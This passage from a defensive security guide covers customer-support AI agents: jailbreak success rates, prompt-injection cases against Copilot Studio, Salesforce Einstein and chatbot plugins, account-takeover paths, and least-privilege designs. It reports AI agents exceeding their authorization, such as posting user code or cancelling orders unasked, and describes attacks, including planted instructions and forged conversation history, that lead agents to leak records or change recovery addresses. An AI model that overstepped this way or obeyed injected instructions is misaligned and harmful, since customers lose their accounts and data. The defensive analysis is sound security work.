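| Orders to disregard the policy | 47.5% | 70.0% |
| Repeating the request | 47.5% | 65.0% |
| Plain request, no strategy | 42.5% | 60.0% |
| "Do Anything Now", a stock jailbreak | 35.0% | 50.0% |

Each row covers 80 runs, so emotional appeals beat a plain request by only six runs, and the order of the middle rows means little. The plain-request result matters more, because a customer with no strategy got the forbidden action in over 40% of runs from an agent whose instructions forbade it. The stock jailbreak did worse than simply asking, perhaps because it is easy to recognise as an attack. The team found that a firm refusal, or signs that the agent had detected bad intent, usually ended an attempt.

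Knowing the policy helps the attacker. CRAFT's success rate on a single try fell from 70.0% to 55.0% without the component that studies the policy. The attackers had the full policy text, which is realistic for cancellation terms that an airline publishes but less realistic for its internal procedures for verifying identity.

A second experiment comes closer to account takeover. The team added a rule to τ-bench's retail policy requiring the agent to authenticate the user before sensitive actions, gave it a tool for doing so, and tested it on 30 tasks. GPT-4o broke the rule in three of 120 runs (2.5%) against CRAFT and never against plain requests. Qwen2.5-70B, an open-weight model, broke it in 31.7% of runs and at least once on 14 of the 30 tasks. The team presents this as a failure to enforce even a simple rule, which is fair for Qwen. GPT-4o's result is also a sign that a short rule with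 a tool attached holds up far better than a long policy whose exceptions depend on what the customer claims.

Persuasion isn't always necessary, because an agent may not treat information as private. *CRMArena-Pro* (Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2025) built two simulated companies in Salesforce, the customer-records system, and asked nine models 240 questions per company that an agent should refuse. Some asked for another customer's phone number or order details, and others for internal figures or unpublished pricing rules. With standard instructions, no model refused more than 2.9% of them in the customer-facing test. These instructions contained no confidentiality rule, so the result describes default behaviour. The measure also counts refusals rather than leaks, so an agent that looked for the data and failed to find it would still score as unaware of confidentiality.

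Mellafe Zuvic tested 27 models on text containing a planted instruction to take an unauthorised action, worded so that the action seemed necessary for the user's task. Each model's score is the share of trials in which it attempted the forbidden call or produced equivalent evidence. The mean score was 0.603 for 12 cheap models suited to high-volume work and 0.189 for 15 flagship models. These were attempts in a sandbox, not breaches, and a company that checked each call could have blocked every one.

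The gap between the groups is large but imprecise. GPT-4o mini scored 1.000 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.000, but both groups contain high outliers, and the source gives no confidence interval for the comparison. One author wrote all the scenarios, and each lasts a single turn. Wording also mattered a great deal. In separate paired tests, GLM-4.7 attempted the forbidden action in 28.3% of trials after a crude instruction and in every trial after one that fitted the task. Support desks answer many chats and so have a financial reason to choose a cheap model, which probably makes the higher average more relevant to them.

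### Newer models, and oversteps nobody asked for

Models have improved a lot since GPT-4o came out in 2024. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3. They built 286 tasks from 44 documented cases in which an agent exceeded its instructions. Each task specifies what the user asked for and which actions go beyond it. In one, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and allows it to consult a forum, but the agent also posts the user's code there.

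The team ran every task with each model at two levels of reasoning effort and in three harnesses, the software that runs a model's tool calls, for 6,864 runs in total. Agents exceeded their authorization in 19.2% of them. The best combination, GPT-5.6 Sol at high effort in one harness, still did so in 10.5%. Overall, the rate was almost the same at low effort (19.3%) and high effort (19.1%). Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, judged the runs, and a human who labelled 100 of them without seeing its verdicts agreed on 97.

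These figures show that an agent can exceed its authority with no thief involved. They don't predict how often a thief would succeed, because the users were honest and the test environment deliberately left the forbidden actions possible. In 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped in 17.6% of runs when someone had planted a malicious instruction and in 23.5% when the pressure to overstep came from ordinary features of the task. A company that only screens messages for attacks would miss the more frequent problem. In a support chat, for example, a customer might ask whether she could cancel an order and find that the agent has cancelled it.

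### What repeated tries do to a small failure rate

If a better model and better instructions reduce an attacker's chance of success to 1% per try, and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* tries succeeds is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That chance is 9.6% after ten tries, just over 50% after 69, and just over 95% after 299.

At five minutes per chat, 69 chats take less than six hours, and a program can run many of them at once. Cutting the failure rate from 1% to 0.1% raises the number of chats needed for an even chance of success to 693. That helps, but the attacker can make up for it by running the program longer.

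Real tries are not fully independent, because some requests are harder than others. If the tries in the airline test had been independent, a 70% chance of success on each would have broken 99% of the tasks within four tries. The measured figure was 85%, because every try failed on three of the 20 tasks. Repeating one approach on a hard request gains less than the formula predicts. However, CRAFT did not adjust its plan after a failed run, whereas a persistent person would.

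An attacker who would accept any account doesn't need his attempts to succeed independently of one another. If he has a 1% chance on each of 10,000 accounts, he will get into 100 on average, even if the successes cluster.

Limits on attempts reduce *n*, and a company should have them. They work best when the attacker keeps returning to one account. Attempts are harder to count when the attacker tries each account once, without signing in and from changing addresses.

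Authorization software that compares the address in a tool call with the addresses on file gives the same answer on the 69th try as on the first. The software may contain a bug, as Meta's did, but rewording the request doesn't help the attacker, and engineers can fix the bug for every chat at once.

### The facts the model lacks

Even a model that nobody could persuade would often have to guess whether a request is authorized. A person's right to redirect an account's reset link depends on whether they have signed in as its owner, which addresses are on file, and perhaps whether the owner recently reported a theft. The request doesn't contain these facts, and for most of them the model's only source is the person in the chat, who may have reason to lie.

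*Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) studies this gap in office work. In its opening example, a user asks an assistant to share the onboarding folder with David Liu, a new engineer. The folder holds a handbook, a setup guide and a "Team Reference Sheet". The assistant shares all three, but the sheet is a headcount-planning document that only HR and managers may see, and HR had left it there temporarily. The user was honest and the request was reasonable. The company's records contained the restriction, but the assistant never saw it.

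A violation counts as policy-invisible, on their definition, when four conditions hold:

- the user explicitly asked for the action;
- the action makes sense given the conversation;
- the tool results contain no information about the policy;
- the action breaks a rule that depends on facts held elsewhere.

The definition assumes a cooperative user, but a support agent dealing with a thief can be in the same position. The thief asks the agent to set a new recovery address, the request makes sense, and the fact that would expose him is in a database field that no tool returned.

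Wu and Gong wrote 60 risky cases and 60 safe ones, ran them on five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and read all 600 runs by hand. The models committed the violation in 90% to 98% of the risky cases. This is partly because the instructions told the agents to be proactive and not to ask unnecessary questions, but companies do give support agents instructions like that, since customers dislike being questioned.

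A tool can give the model the relevant facts, such as the addresses on file or a label like "restricted to HR". This helps, and it's sensible for some tasks. But once the facts are available, the decision is often a simple comparison, such as whether an address is on the list or an account belongs to the session. Ordinary software can make that comparison without reading the customer's story, and using the model instead only adds the risk that someone persuades it to make the wrong decision.

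If the model is given the owner's address to compare with what the customer types, it may also reveal that address to a stranger who words a request cleverly. Separate software can do the comparison and return only "match" or "no match", so the address never enters the model's context.

A company can't check its records to decide whether a photograph shows a parcel damaged in transit or whether a complaint deserves a goodwill refund. A model's judgment may be the best available for these decisions, short of a support worker's, and the company can limit its losses by capping refunds. But the company does hold records that bear on who owns an account, and a mistake about ownership can lead to the loss of the whole account.

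### What training and prompt rules achieve

The case for relying more on the model is better than the failure rates suggest, and it has grown stronger this year. In *Permitted but Unauthorized*, Kanchi (2026) set two agents to work on shared systems, such as a software release pipeline, and gave each a written assignment. Each agent was technically able to interfere with the other's work. When the agents were competing and the interfering action appeared in a list of options with its payoff stated, Claude Sonnet 4.5 took it in 52 of 52 episodes. Under the same conditions, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 took it in none of 100.

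On this evidence, a model can learn to respect a limit that no software enforces, which matters when choosing a model for a support agent. But nobody in the experiment tried to persuade the agents, and the newer models declined mostly because the action would harm the other agent, and less because it fell outside their assignment. Sending a reset link to someone who appears to be a locked-out owner looks helpful, so a model that refuses only when it sees harm might not refuse. A clean record over 100 episodes also doesn't rule out a small failure rate. A model that failed 1% of the time would get through 100 independent episodes without a failure about 37% of the time.

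Rules in the prompt can also reduce violations. Wu and Gong reran their cases with the company's general rules in the instructions, but still withheld facts such as which file was restricted. Violations fell from 95.3% of the risky cases to 40.7%. The improvement depended heavily on the model, as Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate fell to 25% while the smaller GPT-5.4 nano's was still 85%. For the safe cases, they counted violations but not needless refusals, so it is unclear how many more legitimate requests the models refused under the added rules.

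In CRMArena-Pro, Huang and colleagues instructed models to decline requests for sensitive information. On single questions, the instruction raised GPT-4o's refusal rate from 0% to 34.2%, and GPT-4o mini had the highest rate, at 62.9%. Models refused less often in conversations of several turns. Some models also became worse at their ordinary work. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on customer-facing tasks dropped from 38.8% to 33.1%, though several other models barely changed and one improved.

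How a company words and places its policy makes only a limited difference. In tests by Nakash and colleagues, telling the agent that policy outranks the customer did little. Repeating the policy before every reply helped more, and repeating only the relevant parts helped most. Even against that last defence, CRAFT succeeded on more than 80% of the airline tasks when given four tries, on average across five models.

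A company can also encourage agents to ask before acting. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. The comparison is observational, so the tasks where agents stopped to ask may have differed in other ways. Asking also depends on the user being the right person to ask, which an agent can't assume in account recovery.

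A company already running a support agent should still add rules and a stronger model now, because they take minutes or days to put in place and reduce both honest mistakes and casual abuse. They can also help where no one thought to write a check. But they do worse in tests where someone pushes back. A company that lets the agent reset passwords should assume that someone will eventually get the model to request a reset it shouldn't.

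## Listing the agent's powers and cutting them to the task

If someone eventually gets the model to request a tool call it shouldn't, the loss depends on which tools the agent has. Before the first chat, a company's engineers can list every tool, work out which combinations would let a stranger take over an account, and remove or narrow tools until no combination does, so that this protection doesn't depend on how the model behaves.

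### What broad permissions have cost

In 2025 researchers at the security company Zenity attacked a support agent that could read far more than it needed. They had copied a customer-service agent that the consultancy McKinsey built with Microsoft's Copilot Studio, a product for making agents, and connected the copy to a Salesforce test system. *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records* (Mitchell, 2025) reports that the agent revealed its internal tools and then shared complete customer records, all of which were test data.

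SC Media's *Sloppy AI defenses take cybersecurity back to the 1990s, researchers say* (2025) reports that Tamir Ishay Sharbat of Zenity attacked an agent by sending it a series of emails containing instructions, and that it replied without any human action. Sharbat said such agents often filter what comes in and what goes out, but "there's no filter between the LLM and its tools". Microsoft blocked the wording he had used and paid $8,000, according to *Pwn the Enterprise*, the researchers' own account. Sharbat's colleague Michael Bargury thinks a rephrased version would get through. Either way, the attack could expose the whole database only because the agent could read every customer's record while answering one person.

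A second demonstration by the same team comes closer to account takeover. Many companies have a web form that turns a message from the public into a case in Salesforce. The researchers put instructions in such a case. When a salesperson used Einstein, Salesforce's assistant, to look at open cases, it changed the email address on every contact record to one the researchers had chosen. If a company sent its password reset links to those addresses, an attacker could have taken over every account. Salesforce said it already knew of the problem and was working on a fix.

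Attackers don't always need to talk to an agent to misuse its access. In August 2025, attackers used stolen access tokens, which programs present instead of passwords, to export records from the Salesforce systems of hundreds of companies that used Drift, a website chat product owned by Salesloft. The tokens were genuine and belonged to Drift, so the exports looked like requests from Drift. Tokens that expired within minutes and could read only what a chat needs would have been much less useful to the attackers.

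The same weakness turns up in agents that serve a company's own staff. *Confused Deputies in Slack*, Beede's poster at the DEF CON 34 hacker conference, describes a month of authorised attacks on two agents in the workplace chat system Slack, one for IT and security questions and one for software developers. The agents acted through service accounts, which belong to software instead of a person, and these had more permissions than the employee asking. In threads with several people, an agent leaked other employees' Gmail and Zoom data. Attackers could also trick an agent into posting a phishing message to a channel that the whole staff could read.

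### Taking the inventory

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, recommends keeping an inventory of an agent's approved capabilities and the expected effect of each. It distinguishes what an agent can reach from its blast radius, the harm that remains possible after controls are applied. In one example, an agent summarises customer cases and drafts replies. If a person has to approve each reply, the agent can't send anything alone, but it has already read the sensitive records by then. An inventory that lists only the tools that change things would leave out this access.

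For a support agent, the work goes roughly as follows.

1. Export the list of tools from the live configuration of the host program. Design documents tend to leave out the tool that somebody added for a trial.
2. Read the code behind each tool and note every input it accepts, including optional ones. A reset tool with an optional address field is far more dangerous than one without it.
3. Find the credential behind each tool and list everything that credential permits, which may be much more than the tool does.
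4. Note what a successful call discloses or changes, and whether anyone can reverse it.
5. Decide whether the call could help someone gain control of an account, either directly or by supplying a fact that some other check accepts as proof.
6. Name a person who answers for the tool, and redo its entry whenever the tool changes. OpenAI warns that a connector that only reads today may gain a write action in an update.

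When engineers at the invented kitchen shop list the agent's tools, they find ten. The shop had only five in mind: the lookups, refund, reset and email change.

| Tool (invented shop) | Reads or writes | Whose authority | Can the shop undo it? | Does it affect who controls the account? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search help pages | Reads | None, as the pages are public | Nothing to undo | No |
| Open a ticket | Writes | A key that can only create tickets | Yes, by closing it | Only if someone acts on a false ticket |
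| Read order status | Reads | Company credential | No | Indirectly, if it shows the postcode |
| Read profile | Reads | Company credential | No | Indirectly, as it shows the email address and postcode |
| Resend receipt | Writes (sends an email) | Company credential | No | Indirectly, if the person in the chat can choose the address |
| Change display name | Writes | Company credential | Yes | No |
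| Change delivery address | Writes | Company credential | Until a parcel ships | Indirectly, as it changes the postcode |
| Issue refund | Writes | Company credential | Rarely, once the money has gone | No |
| Change recovery address | Writes | Company credential | Only if the shop kept the old address and can tell who the owner is | Yes |
| Send reset link | Writes (sends an email) | Company credential | Until someone uses the link | Yes |

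Eight of the ten tools run on the shop's single company credential, which OWASP would call an excessive permission. The agent can therefore reach more than the table shows, because a bug in the receipt tool, for example, could expose anything the credential can access.

The last column depends on the shop's procedures. Reading a profile affects control of the account only because the shop accepts an email address and a postcode as proof of identity. If the shop stopped doing that, three of the four "indirectly" entries would no longer apply, and the receipt tool would matter mostly for privacy.

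### Tracing takeover paths

A list of individual tools doesn't show what they can do together. OpenAI recommends testing capabilities in combination, such as access to sensitive data paired with the ability to send messages externally. It is quicker to start from the takeover and work backwards to the tools that would allow it than to test every combination, though a script could do the latter: ten tools make 90 ordered pairs and 720 ordered triples.

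The shop has no two-factor authentication, so anyone who can open a working reset link for an account can take control of it. The send-reset tool emails the link to the recovery address on file, and another tool can change that address. An attacker therefore needs the agent to make only two calls, one to change the recovery address to his own and one to send the reset link. Each call looks routine in the log.

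Removing the tool that sends the reset link doesn't stop the attack, because the shop's login page has a "forgot password" button that sends a link to the address on file for anyone who asks. The attacker can change the address in the chat and finish on the website. Removing the tool that changes the recovery address blocks both versions of the attack.

| Takeover path | What breaks it |
|---|---|
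| Change recovery address, then send reset link | Removing the tool that changes the recovery address |
| Change recovery address, then press "forgot password" on the website | The same removal; taking away the reset tool has no effect |
| Send reset link to an address typed in the chat, if the tool accepts one | Removing the address input |
| Read profile, then quote the email address and postcode to a support worker as proof | Withholding those facts, or no longer accepting them as proof |
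| Change delivery address, then quote the new postcode as proof | No longer accepting the postcode as proof |
| Open a ticket with a false story, so that a support worker or another agent changes the address | Requiring full proof of identity from whoever opened the ticket |

The third path is the one Meta described in its letter about Instagram. The last three end outside the chat, at the telephone desk or in the ticket queue, so someone auditing only the agent would miss them. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) addresses this kind of problem in general and proposes checking, at the design stage, how permissions spread across several of a company's agents may combine. The Einstein attack shows why this check is worth doing, since the public web form had no power over contact records but the assistant that read the cases did.

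### Three tools for the logged-out chat

Someone who hasn't signed in could be anyone, so the shop limits the logged-out chat to actions it would let anyone take. It keeps two of the existing tools, searching the help pages and opening a ticket, and adds a new one called "Start recovery." This tool takes a username and sends a reset link to the address on file for that account. It has no field for an address, so the user can't have the link sent elsewhere.

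The tool also returns the same message whether or not the username exists, so a visitor can't use it to find out who shops there. The model never sees the email address. A stranger who gives Ruth's username can trigger an unwanted email to her, and the shop should limit how often this can happen, but the stranger doesn't get access to her account.

This goes further than repairing the address comparison that failed at Instagram, because the chat in the shop's version supplies no address to compare. The underlying function may still accept an address from other parts of the company's software, so the engineers need to make sure the chat can't reach that function by another route.

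Cutting tools this far makes support harder to get, mostly for locked-out owners. If Ruth has lost her old inbox, she can only open a ticket and wait for a support worker. The next section covers the rules for proving who she is, but the shop has to staff the queue, or the cut only moves the failure from the agent to the queue. Logged-out visitors also can't ask the agent where a parcel is, but the shop could put a link in the dispatch email that shows that one order.

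Surapani and colleagues argue that the field should judge a least-privilege mechanism by its false denials and the burden it puts on users, as well as by the attacks it prevents. The shop can make a rough start by counting the logged-out chats that end in a ticket for something a signed-in customer could have settled herself.

In the signed-in chat, the agent can keep eight of its ten tools. It loses the two that change the recovery address and send a reset link, because a signed-in customer can do both on the settings page. This also resolves the case of Ruth's trade account, because an agent with no tool for changing the email can't break the rule about signed forms.

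### Narrow tools instead of general ones

The shop could remove "change recovery address" only because it was a separate tool. Many systems offer a more general tool, such as a function that takes an account, a field name and a new value. The same function would change the display name, the delivery address and the recovery address, so the shop couldn't remove one of these powers without losing all three.

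The case for general tools is weaker for a support desk than for an assistant that writes software, because a support desk gets the same few dozen requests over and over. One general tool covers requests that nobody has thought of yet. Narrow tools take longer to write, each needs an entry in the inventory, and the model has more descriptions to choose from.

Removing whole tools is also only the coarsest way to apply least privilege. Surapani and colleagues distinguish five levels:

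- which tools the model can see;
- whether the current step needs the tool it picked;
- which object, recipient or amount goes into the call;
- how much data comes back to the model;
- how much authority an agent passes on to another agent working under it.

At the shop, the profile tool passes the first two levels and fails the fourth. A customer who asks where her parcel will go needs only the delivery address, so the tool can leave out her email address and payment details. The third level needs software that inspects each call, which a later section describes.

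When a company connects its agent to a service such as Google's or Microsoft's instead of writing the tools itself, it must choose among permissions that the vendor defines. The rule "choose the smallest one that works" doesn't always identify a single permission. In *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, Xu (2026) checked the permission tables that the two companies publish, counting one permission as smaller than another if the other allows everything it does. Xu found no single smallest choice for 29.8% to 33.3% of tasks in Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's business services, and for 3.2% of tasks built from Google's resources.

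In one of Xu's examples, either of two Google permissions is enough to read the metadata of a database project. One allows 286 operations across 10 services, including writes, while the other is read-only but allows 565 operations across 27 services. Which is safer depends on whether the company is more worried about tampering or disclosure. A vendor's risk rating may not help with the choice. Microsoft gives the same rating to two permissions that would each be enough for the same task, although one reaches 355 endpoints and the other reaches 11.

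Xu generated the tasks from the tables, so the rates don't show how often the problem occurs in working agents. Six leading models, asked to choose from mixed lists, picked a minimal permission in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions. But in 22.1% they chose one that another option matched or beat on all four of Xu's risk measures. An engineer can let a model propose the permission but should check the alternatives before approving it. For a support agent, the inventory's last column is a reasonable tie-breaker, and a permission that doesn't give access to recovery addresses is usually better even if it lets the agent read somewhat more.

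### Separate agents for logged-in and logged-out visitors

The shop now has two lists of tools, one of three and one of eight, and runs a separate agent for each. The host program chooses which agent to start based on the session, which the model can't alter. If a single agent held both lists and was instructed to use the short one for strangers, access would again depend on the model following its instructions.

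The separation works only if the credentials are separate too. The logged-out agent should have a key that lets it only search help pages, create tickets and start a recovery, and it should have no access to the company credential. Otherwise a bug in one of its three tools could expose the whole customer database.

Running two agents means testing and updating two configurations. It can also inconvenience customers, because someone who signs in halfway through a chat moves to a different agent and may have to explain the problem again. The shop could carry over the transcript, but then the agent with more tools receives text typed by an unidentified person. This does little harm if that person was the customer, but on a shared computer it might have been someone else.

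Tickets pose the same risk if the shop later adds an internal agent that reads them and can edit accounts. A stranger's ticket then becomes input to an agent with powers that the shop deliberately kept from him. The internal agent should treat what the ticket says as claims to check, and it should probably not have the tool that changes recovery addresses.

### Short-lived tokens that carry the customer's rights

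Splitting the agents does not stop Owen, who signs in properly and then supplies Ruth's account number. The remedy is to give the agent only the signed-in customer's rights for the length of the chat.

OAuth is the standard by which a program gets access to someone's account without receiving the password. The program obtains an access token, and the token lists scopes, which are the kinds of operation it permits. An extension called token exchange, RFC 8693, lets software trade one token for another. Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, describe it as a way to issue a further token that records on whose behalf a program acts. At the shop it would work like this:

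1. Owen signs in, and the host program receives a token that identifies him.
2. The host sends this token to the shop's authorization server and asks for one that the order system will accept.
3. The server returns a new token that names Owen as the customer and the agent as the party acting for him. It permits only what the agent needs and expires after a few minutes.
4. The host attaches the new token to each call, and the order system takes the account from the token. If the call contains Ruth's number, the system refuses it.

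The model never sees the token and can't change the name in it. The token is close to the capability Hardy wanted for his compiler, since Owen can hand over only the access he has. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) notes that OAuth can also tie a token to one audience, so a token stolen from the order system would be useless at the refund system.

Dantuluri and Sundi measured how much such narrowing helps in a simulation with 8,100 possible actions. Across 2,000 random scenarios, a hijacked agent with one broad token could reach all 8,100, while one with narrowed tokens could reach 1.5 on average. The size of this gap is not very informative, because the test defines the broad token as allowing every action and the narrowed one as covering only the assigned job. They work for VotalAI, which sells a product of this kind. More usefully, they found that the number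 of actions a hijacked agent could reach with narrowed tokens stayed the same as the system grew.

On their reading, token exchange records who delegated to whom and supports short-lived tokens, but it doesn't tie a token to the program that received it, and it doesn't cancel tokens. In Beede's test, access to GitHub persisted even after someone had disconnected it. OpenAI treats stopping an agent and revoking its credentials as separate operations, because ending a task may leave its tokens valid elsewhere. A company that relies on expiry or on a "disconnect" button should test whether the system refuses an old token.

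The main work is changing the systems behind the agent. An order database that has always used one service account needs new code to read customer tokens and act on them, and in an old system that may be a larger job than building the agent. The exchange itself is fast. Dantuluri and Sundi timed it at about 5.4 microseconds on a laptop, though a real deployment adds a network request.

Scoped tokens leave two gaps. A scope restricts the kind of operation but not its values, as *Beyond OAuth* (2026) points out, so a token that permits refunds permits a refund of any amount within the account. A locked-out customer also has no token to exchange, so the recovery tool has to run on the company's own authority. This is the strongest reason to keep the tool as narrow as "start recovery".

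### Patterns that limit what a message can do

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, approach the problem from the side of the text that the model reads. Their principle is that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger a consequential action. They offer six ways to build an agent that meets it, each of which gives up some flexibility:

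- *Action-selector.* The model turns a request into one of a fixed set of actions and never sees the results.
- *Plan-then-execute.* The model commits to a list of tool calls before it reads any outside data, so the data can't add a call.
- *Map-reduce.* A separate model with no dangerous tools reads each document and returns something tightly limited, such as yes or no.
- *Dual LLM.* A model with tools never reads untrusted text, and a model without tools reads it. Ordinary software passes values between them.
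- *Code-then-execute.* The model writes a short program, which then runs on the untrusted data.
- *Context-minimization.* The software deletes the customer's message once it has served its purpose, so that it can't influence the reply.

One of the paper's case studies is a support agent for a furniture retailer. It answers questions about shop hours and prices, and it can file returns, book installations and cancel orders. The simplest design uses a classifier to reject questions unrelated to furniture. An attacker can get past it by combining a related question with an unrelated one, because the classifier classifies the message as a whole. A stricter design compares each request with a list of approved requests and runs the one that matches, but it blocks reasonable requests that aren't on the list. A third design is for cases where the model has to summarise the result, and it removes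 the customer's original wording first.

The study attributes one customer acting on another's order to poor implementation. It says the retailer can prevent this by asking for credentials at the moment of the action, or by limiting the model to one user's data for the whole session. This advice is sound and amounts to using the delegated token. The study then names keeping the agent on the subject of furniture as the main remaining problem, since someone could screenshot an off-topic or embarrassing answer. That order of priorities may be right for a shop with sign-in and returns, but it would be wrong for account recovery, where the agent serves people who have no credentials to give.

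The action-selector pattern is the closest fit for the shop's logged-out chat. In the paper's example, the model answers a request for a new password by sending the customer to the settings page. That works for a signed-in customer, but a locked-out customer can't open the page and needs a fixed action such as "start recovery". The pattern guarantees that a message can trigger only actions on the list, so its safety depends on engineers leaving out actions such as "change recovery address".

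### Meta's Rule of Two and a recovery agent

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives a quick test for the same danger. Until researchers can reliably detect prompt injection, it says, an agent should have no more than two of three properties in one session:

- [A] it processes untrustworthy input;
- [B] it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- [C] it can change something or communicate externally.

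An agent that needs all three should not act on its own. It needs supervision, by human approval or "another reliable means of validation".

A recovery agent that works the way the Instagram tool appeared to work has all three properties. Anyone can type to it [A], it works on private accounts [B], and it sends links [C]. A company could bring it within the rule by removing one of them. Without [C], the agent would explain the procedure and leave every step to the website. Without [B], it would look much like the shop's three-tool chat, which has no access to customer data and can't choose who receives the message. Meta's wording leaves it unclear whether the power to start a recovery counts as access to a sensitive system.

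Meta's public-facing example, a travel assistant, keeps [A] (reading the web) and [B] (holding private information) and asks a human to confirm every booking or payment. That check doesn't work for account recovery, because a thief in the chat would confirm the request. Either a support worker or the account owner, contacted through the address on file, has to approve it instead.

Meta published the rule on October 31, 2025, less than five months before it launched the support assistant. The public record doesn't show whether Meta applied the rule to the recovery tool, and doing so might not have prevented the takeovers. A reviewer who found that the tool had all three properties could have cited the comparison of addresses as the reliable validation the rule calls for, but that comparison had the bug. Meta also says that the rule supplements least privilege and that satisfying it isn't enough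 to protect against excessive privileges. An agent with only [B] and [C] satisfies the rule even if it holds a credential for every account.

### Software that works out the smallest permission

Engineers can limit a support agent's tools by hand because its tasks are predictable. Researchers have also built systems that do this automatically for assistants whose tasks change with every request.

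*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) starts from the scopes that services such as Gmail already publish. It treats one scope as broader than another if it allows everything the other allows and more. For each request, the agent submits the calls it plans to make, and the software searches for the set of scopes that covers them all with the lowest total weight. A scope's weight is based on the number of methods it opens. The software asks the user to approve any new scopes, and another component blocks any call outside what the user granted.

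The search matters because services often accept several scopes for the same function. In Google Calendar, 24 of 37 methods work with scopes from more than one branch of the hierarchy, so picking the narrowest scope for each call may not give the smallest set overall. When Zhu and colleagues asked language models to choose the scopes instead, commercial models found the smallest set 70% to 83% of the time and open ones 20% to 34%. The software also found six real connectors with more permission than they needed, and it added 1% to 7% to running time. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, 18% to 60% of requests needed the user's approval, depending on the kind of user. A language model generated all the requests, so real ones may differ.

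*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) limits which tools an agent can call and what values it can pass to them. A language model reads the user's request and writes a policy, such as "allow messages to Alice only", and ordinary software checks every call against it. The model may propose changes as the agent learns more, and a solver checks whether each change narrows or widens the policy. Changes that narrow it take effect at once, but any that widen it need approval, so a planted instruction that leads the model to propose a new power can't add that power unless someone accepts the change.

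Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a benchmark of planted instructions, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on another, ASB. The agent stayed about as useful as before on both. In these tests, the software automatically approved every policy change that widened the agent's permissions, to imitate a careless user. Only 6% of policy changes widened them. When a person reviewed the policies, the success rate on AgentDojo fell to zero. In most of the attacks that still succeeded on ASB, the malicious tool closely resembled one that the task needed.

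*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) raises two objections to an earlier version of Progent. The first is that Progent checks only tool calls, so it doesn't stop harmful text in a reply. The second is that its guarantee depends on the policies being right, and people and models make mistakes in writing them. The second objection is weaker against the later version, where a wrong change can't widen the policy without approval, but a model still writes the initial policy.

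The greater difficulty for a support desk is that both systems trust the user. MiniScope assumes that the person who presses "allow" is entitled to do so, and Progent builds its first policy from the user's request, which it assumes is honest. Both were designed for an assistant that works for its owner, where the attack arrives in someone else's email. In the shop's logged-out chat, the stranger is the user. If he asks for a new recovery address on Ruth's account, a policy written to fit his request would allow it, and he would approve any wider permissions himself.

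To avoid this, a company using Progent can set permanent rules that override anything the model writes, including rules that forbid a tool outright. The shop could use one to block changes to recovery addresses in every chat. Its engineers would still have to make that decision by hand, as they did with the inventory.

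## Establishing who is asking: sessions, codes and account recovery

The shop's short-lived tokens carry only the signed-in customer's rights, which protects Ruth unless a stranger passes as her and receives the same token she does. The main rule for preventing this is that identity comes from a verified session held by the company's server, never from what anyone says in the chat.

Chat messages contain only claims about who is asking. A session starts only after the person does something, such as enter a password, and it relies on a secret that the server can check without reading the conversation.

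### What the server should remember

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (SP 800-63B-4, 2025) set out how a session should work. NIST, the US standards institute, writes them for federal agencies, but any company can adopt them. When a customer signs in, the server generates a random secret of at least 64 bits and sends it to her browser, usually in a cookie. The browser sends the secret back with every later request, and the server uses it to look up her account.

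At the invented shop, the session record holds Ruth's customer number and how and when she signed in. The server should also write the result of any identity check made during the chat into this record, and the tools should read it there. If Ruth enters a correct code and the only trace is a line in the transcript saying that the customer is verified, every later decision depends on that text.

### When the visitor can rewrite the conversation

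A transcript is a poor place to record who the visitor is because the visitor may be able to change it. A language model doesn't retain earlier messages, so the software around it resends the conversation with each new message. Some chat software stores the conversation in the visitor's browser, which sends it back each time, so the visitor can edit earlier messages.

Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Meets the Web*, examined 17 plugins that let small businesses add a chatbot running on a commercial model to their websites. Eight of them, used by about 8,000 sites, accepted the conversation history from the browser without checking that it was genuine, so a visitor could insert messages the chatbot had never written. Seven of the eight also let visitors insert system messages, which normally carry the developer's instructions. Forged conversations made attempts to make the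 chatbots behave in unintended ways three to eight times as effective.

Probably fewer than 8,000 sites were exposed, because only 125 of the 200 sites that the team spot-checked had a working chatbot. The developers of the most popular plugin fixed the flaw after the team reported it. None of the eight plugins showed the forged messages in the site owner's dashboard, so an owner reading the logs would have seen no sign of an attack.

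The experiments tested tasks such as getting a customer-service bot to write code. On a support desk, the same gap could let a stranger insert a fake earlier message in which the agent confirms the stranger's identity. The company can prevent this by storing the conversation on its server, as some of the other plugins did, or by signing each message so the server can detect changes.

Eurostar, the cross-Channel train operator, had a similar fault in its chatbot. Hackread's *Eurostar Accused Researchers of Blackmail for Reporting AI Chatbot Flaws* reports that researchers at the security firm Pen Test Partners notified the company in June 2025 and published their findings that December. The server checked only the latest message for safety, so the researchers could edit earlier ones on their own screen and get past the chatbot's rules. It also didn't verify conversation and message identifiers,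 which might have let someone add content to another person's chat. CX Today's *Eurostar’s Chatbot Goes Off the Rails, Security Firm Finds* traced the four reported flaws to interface controls that the server did not consistently enforce.

A developer of Promptfoo, a tool for testing language models, replied in *eurostar chatbot analysis* that most of this wasn't a vulnerability, because the researchers hadn't shown that they crossed a security boundary, for example by accessing another user's data. That is a fair reading of the harm they demonstrated, since City AM's *Eurostar’s new AI chatbot left customers exposed* reports that customer information stayed behind login barriers. The same design would be far more serious in an agent that can change accounts, so a company should fix it before connecting any tools.

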